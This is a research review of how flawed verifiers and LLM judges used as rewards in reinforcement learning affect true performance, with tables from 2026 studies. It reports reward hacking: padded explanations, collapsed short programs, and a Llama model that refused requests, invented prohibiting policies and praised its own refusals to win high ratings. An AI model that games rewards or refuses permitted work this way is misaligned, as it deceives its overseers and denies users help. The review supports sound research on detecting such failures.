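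Most training experiments can't measure the true reward of every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where this is possible. A model is given a request that a set of access rules allowed or blocked, and has to explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. There are ten features and only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every valid reason exactly. The true reward combines precision (the share of named features that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant features that the model names).

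They then made seven kinds of worse verifier and compared each with the exact verifier before training. The reward gap is the average absolute difference between the two verifiers' rewards. Selection error is the probability that the worse verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each verifier. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

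| Verifier | Weakness | Reward gap | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Old rules | One rule is missing | 0.031–0.057 | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | An LLM reads the explanation | | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| 5% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.821 |
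| 15% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.156 | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.271 | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.629 | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. The model learned to name nearly every feature, for example eight when three would do. In one run, the verifier's average score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. The recall-only verifier led to the same padding.

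Selection error predicted most of the damage, but the outcome-only verifier is an exception. It had the highest selection error but did less harm than the sufficiency verifier, because it soon gave every response the same reward, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps in which rewards differed within a group. The loss of true reward, compared with exact training, was about 1.81 times this product for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 times for those that score too low. With a selection error of 0.2 and rewards that differ within a group in half of the steps, the predicted losses are 0.18 and 0.08.

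The table can't show that selection error is a better predictor than the reward gap, because the two rank the verifiers in almost the same order. The verifier with old rules is better evidence for this. By the end of training its scores were more than 0.3 too low on average, yet the model did as well as with the exact reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so an error that lowers every score equally has no effect. The LLM judge was also harmless, although its scores were 0.15 too high at the start of training and Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit it.

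They repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. Training on the sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. Scoring too high again did more harm than scoring too low, with a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). The formula is therefore useful for ranking verifiers by risk, but not for predicting how far the true reward will fall.

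Experiments with random errors differ on whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm. False accepts did more harm in Rad and colleagues' Python tasks, but Arunkumar and colleagues note that false rejects did more harm in the GSM8K tests.

### Ranking accuracy, AUC and ECE for a coding judge

Shum and colleagues compared two judges of coding agents' work. The judges seemed almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with judge A raising the share of software issues solved by 4.7 percentage points and judge B by 4.5. But A had a higher AUC (0.764 versus 0.669) and a lower ECE (0.077 versus 0.210). When each judge supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, the model trained with A improved steadily, while the model trained with B collapsed.

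It makes sense that top-choice accuracy was a poor guide, because picking the best attempt depends only on the top of the ranking, whereas training uses every attempt's score. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of AUC and ECE, since A was better on both. The judges also learned from different sets of 20,000 examples. A's came from several sources and had two successes per failure, while B's came from one source and had four failures per success.

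A second experiment has the same limitation. A model trained on the final judge's scores solved 20.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Live, a set of recent software issues, and a model trained on a poorly calibrated judge's scores solved 12.0%. The poorly calibrated judge had learned from 5,000 examples and the final one from about 100,000. The model trained with the best reward, which combined the final judge's score with test results, scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for test results alone.

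A calibrated score doesn't in general give the same average update as the true verdict, although Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically that it does. For example, a surrogate that gives every response the overall pass rate is perfectly calibrated, but all its rewards are equal, so the average update is zero. Their argument holds only if the score equals the probability of success for each individual attempt, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

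GRPO doesn't need calibrated scores either. Halving every score can make the ECE much worse, but it doesn't change the normalised rewards. ECE may still be a useful warning sign, since a judge with large errors at some scores probably also ranks many responses wrongly.

### Judges that agree with the reference

High agreement with a reference before training doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will work well as a reward either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference for general writing and question answering, where no exact check exists. They trained smaller judges to predict its ratings from 0 to 9. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave a rating directly. The judges then supplied the rewards for training three other models.

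Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

| Judge | Agreement before training | Reference's ratings of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Ended low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Stayed low |
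| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | High |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training with one of the two judges that had the lowest agreement produced models that the reference rated highly. In every case, the judge used in training ended up giving near-maximum ratings.

The successful models were also hacking the reference. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick in every one. The model refused the request, invented a policy that prohibited it, and added a note praising the refusal. Rewriting the reference's instructions to describe this trick didn't stop it from working. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the model scored 89.6% for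 creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The small judges probably learned the reference's errors by copying its reasoning, so the reference also overrated the responses they overrated. An ECE measured against gpt-oss-120b would not reveal these shared errors. Liu and colleagues found the problem only by reading the responses.

### Relabelling during training

If training moves the model towards responses that the surrogate overrates, a developer can keep labelling those responses and retraining the surrogate. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested this on very short programs made from six arithmetic operations. The true reward was the share of eight test cases that a program got right, and the surrogate predicted it from the program's text. A search algorithm made small changes to a program for 250 steps, always moving to the version with the highest score.

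The search got stuck on programs with a true reward of 0.178 when the surrogate never changed. When Reddy and Karmakar ran 25 of the visited programs every 25 steps and retrained the surrogate on the results, the true reward reached 0.297. It reached 0.869 when the search used the true reward as the score. Retraining therefore recovered only about a sixth of the loss, because the surrogate was too simple to do much better.

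They also tracked the parts of the Brier score over twelve rounds of relabelling, for predictions of whether a program would pass at least two of the eight test cases. Reliability, which measures miscalibration, fell from 0.0064 to 0.0039. Resolution, which measures how well the scores separate good programs from bad ones, rose from 0.051 to 0.101. If the uncertainty term stayed the same, 95% of the improvement in the Brier score came from resolution. A developer who tracked only ECE would have missed the gain in resolution.

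Recalibrating the scores without retraining can't help in the same way. Recalibrating with an increasing function leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the surrogate still picks the same candidate. When Reddy and Karmakar recalibrated an LLM judge of real code, its average error fell by 30%, but the average overestimate for the most overrated programs grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

They then used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the MBPP Python tasks. The surrogate was again a simple model of the program's text. The table shows averages over the last 25 of 400 steps, with one run per reward.

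| Reward used in training | Average reward | True reward from running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Surrogate, updated with an LLM judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Surrogate, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 |

When the surrogate stayed fixed, the true reward rose to 0.617 and then collapsed, and the model ended up writing programs only about 17 tokens long. Running the tests on 10% of responses and updating the surrogate every 25 steps prevented most of the collapse, but the surrogate still overstated the true reward by 0.131. Labels from an LLM judge helped less because they differed from the test results by 0.32 on average.

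Reddy and Karmakar had hoped the surrogate's average absolute error on the labelled responses would warn of overstatement, but it had almost no correlation with the size of the overstatement. This isn't very surprising, because absolute error counts responses scored too low as well as those scored too high. The mean residual on a random sample of the same responses would estimate the overstatement directly.

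### Auditing what the surrogate selects

In Reddy and Karmakar's first experiment, which programs were labeled mattered more than how many. They scored each surrogate by comparing the true reward of its top choice with that of the best program available, averaged over different numbers of candidates. Training on 150 programs selected by the surrogate gave a score of 0.617, while training on 1,500 random programs gave 0.595. In a larger version, 300 selected programs beat 3,000 random ones. Choosing programs on which several surrogates disagreed was barely better than choosing at random.

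The advantage disappeared on real code, where one surrogate had to judge many different problems. With 720 labels each, selected programs gave 0.147 and random ones 0.170. Reddy and Karmakar ruled out two explanations but don't know the cause.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) gives a theorem about checking a surrogate, as opposed to training it. The surrogate picks the highest-scoring candidate from a pool of N. If it seriously overrates a share p of all candidates, and these get the highest scores, it picks one of them whenever the pool contains any. The probability that the pool does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np when Np is small. An error that affects one candidate in 1,000 can therefore spoil about 10% of the choices from pools of 100.

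Suppose the surrogate selects one candidate from each pool of N, and an audit must guarantee that at most a share ρ of the selected candidates are overrated. This takes on the order of N/ρ labels if the audit labels random candidates, but on the order of 1/ρ if it labels only selected ones. With N = 100, ρ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, an audit that finds no overrated candidates takes about 5,840 labels on random candidates or 59 on selected ones.

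Ma and Zhao also show that average accuracy can't replace such an audit. Two surrogates can have the same mean squared error even if one always picks the best candidate and the other always picks the worst. Even when the errors average zero, the chosen candidate tends to be overrated, because a high score is partly luck. For typical errors of 0.1 and pools of 100 candidates, they show that the average overestimate is at most 0.43 and give an example where it is at least 0.15.

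The saving applies only to checking whether the selected candidate is overrated. Checking whether the surrogate missed a much better candidate takes on the order of N/ρ labels in the worst case, and Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit design can improve on that order. Estimating the overall pass rate still requires labeling a random sample rather than the top choices.

An audit of this kind is valid for one version of the surrogate and one source of candidates. In reinforcement learning the model changes at every step, so an audit at step 100 may not hold at step 200. In the run with the fixed surrogate, an audit near the peak would have measured a true reward of about 0.6, ten times the final value.
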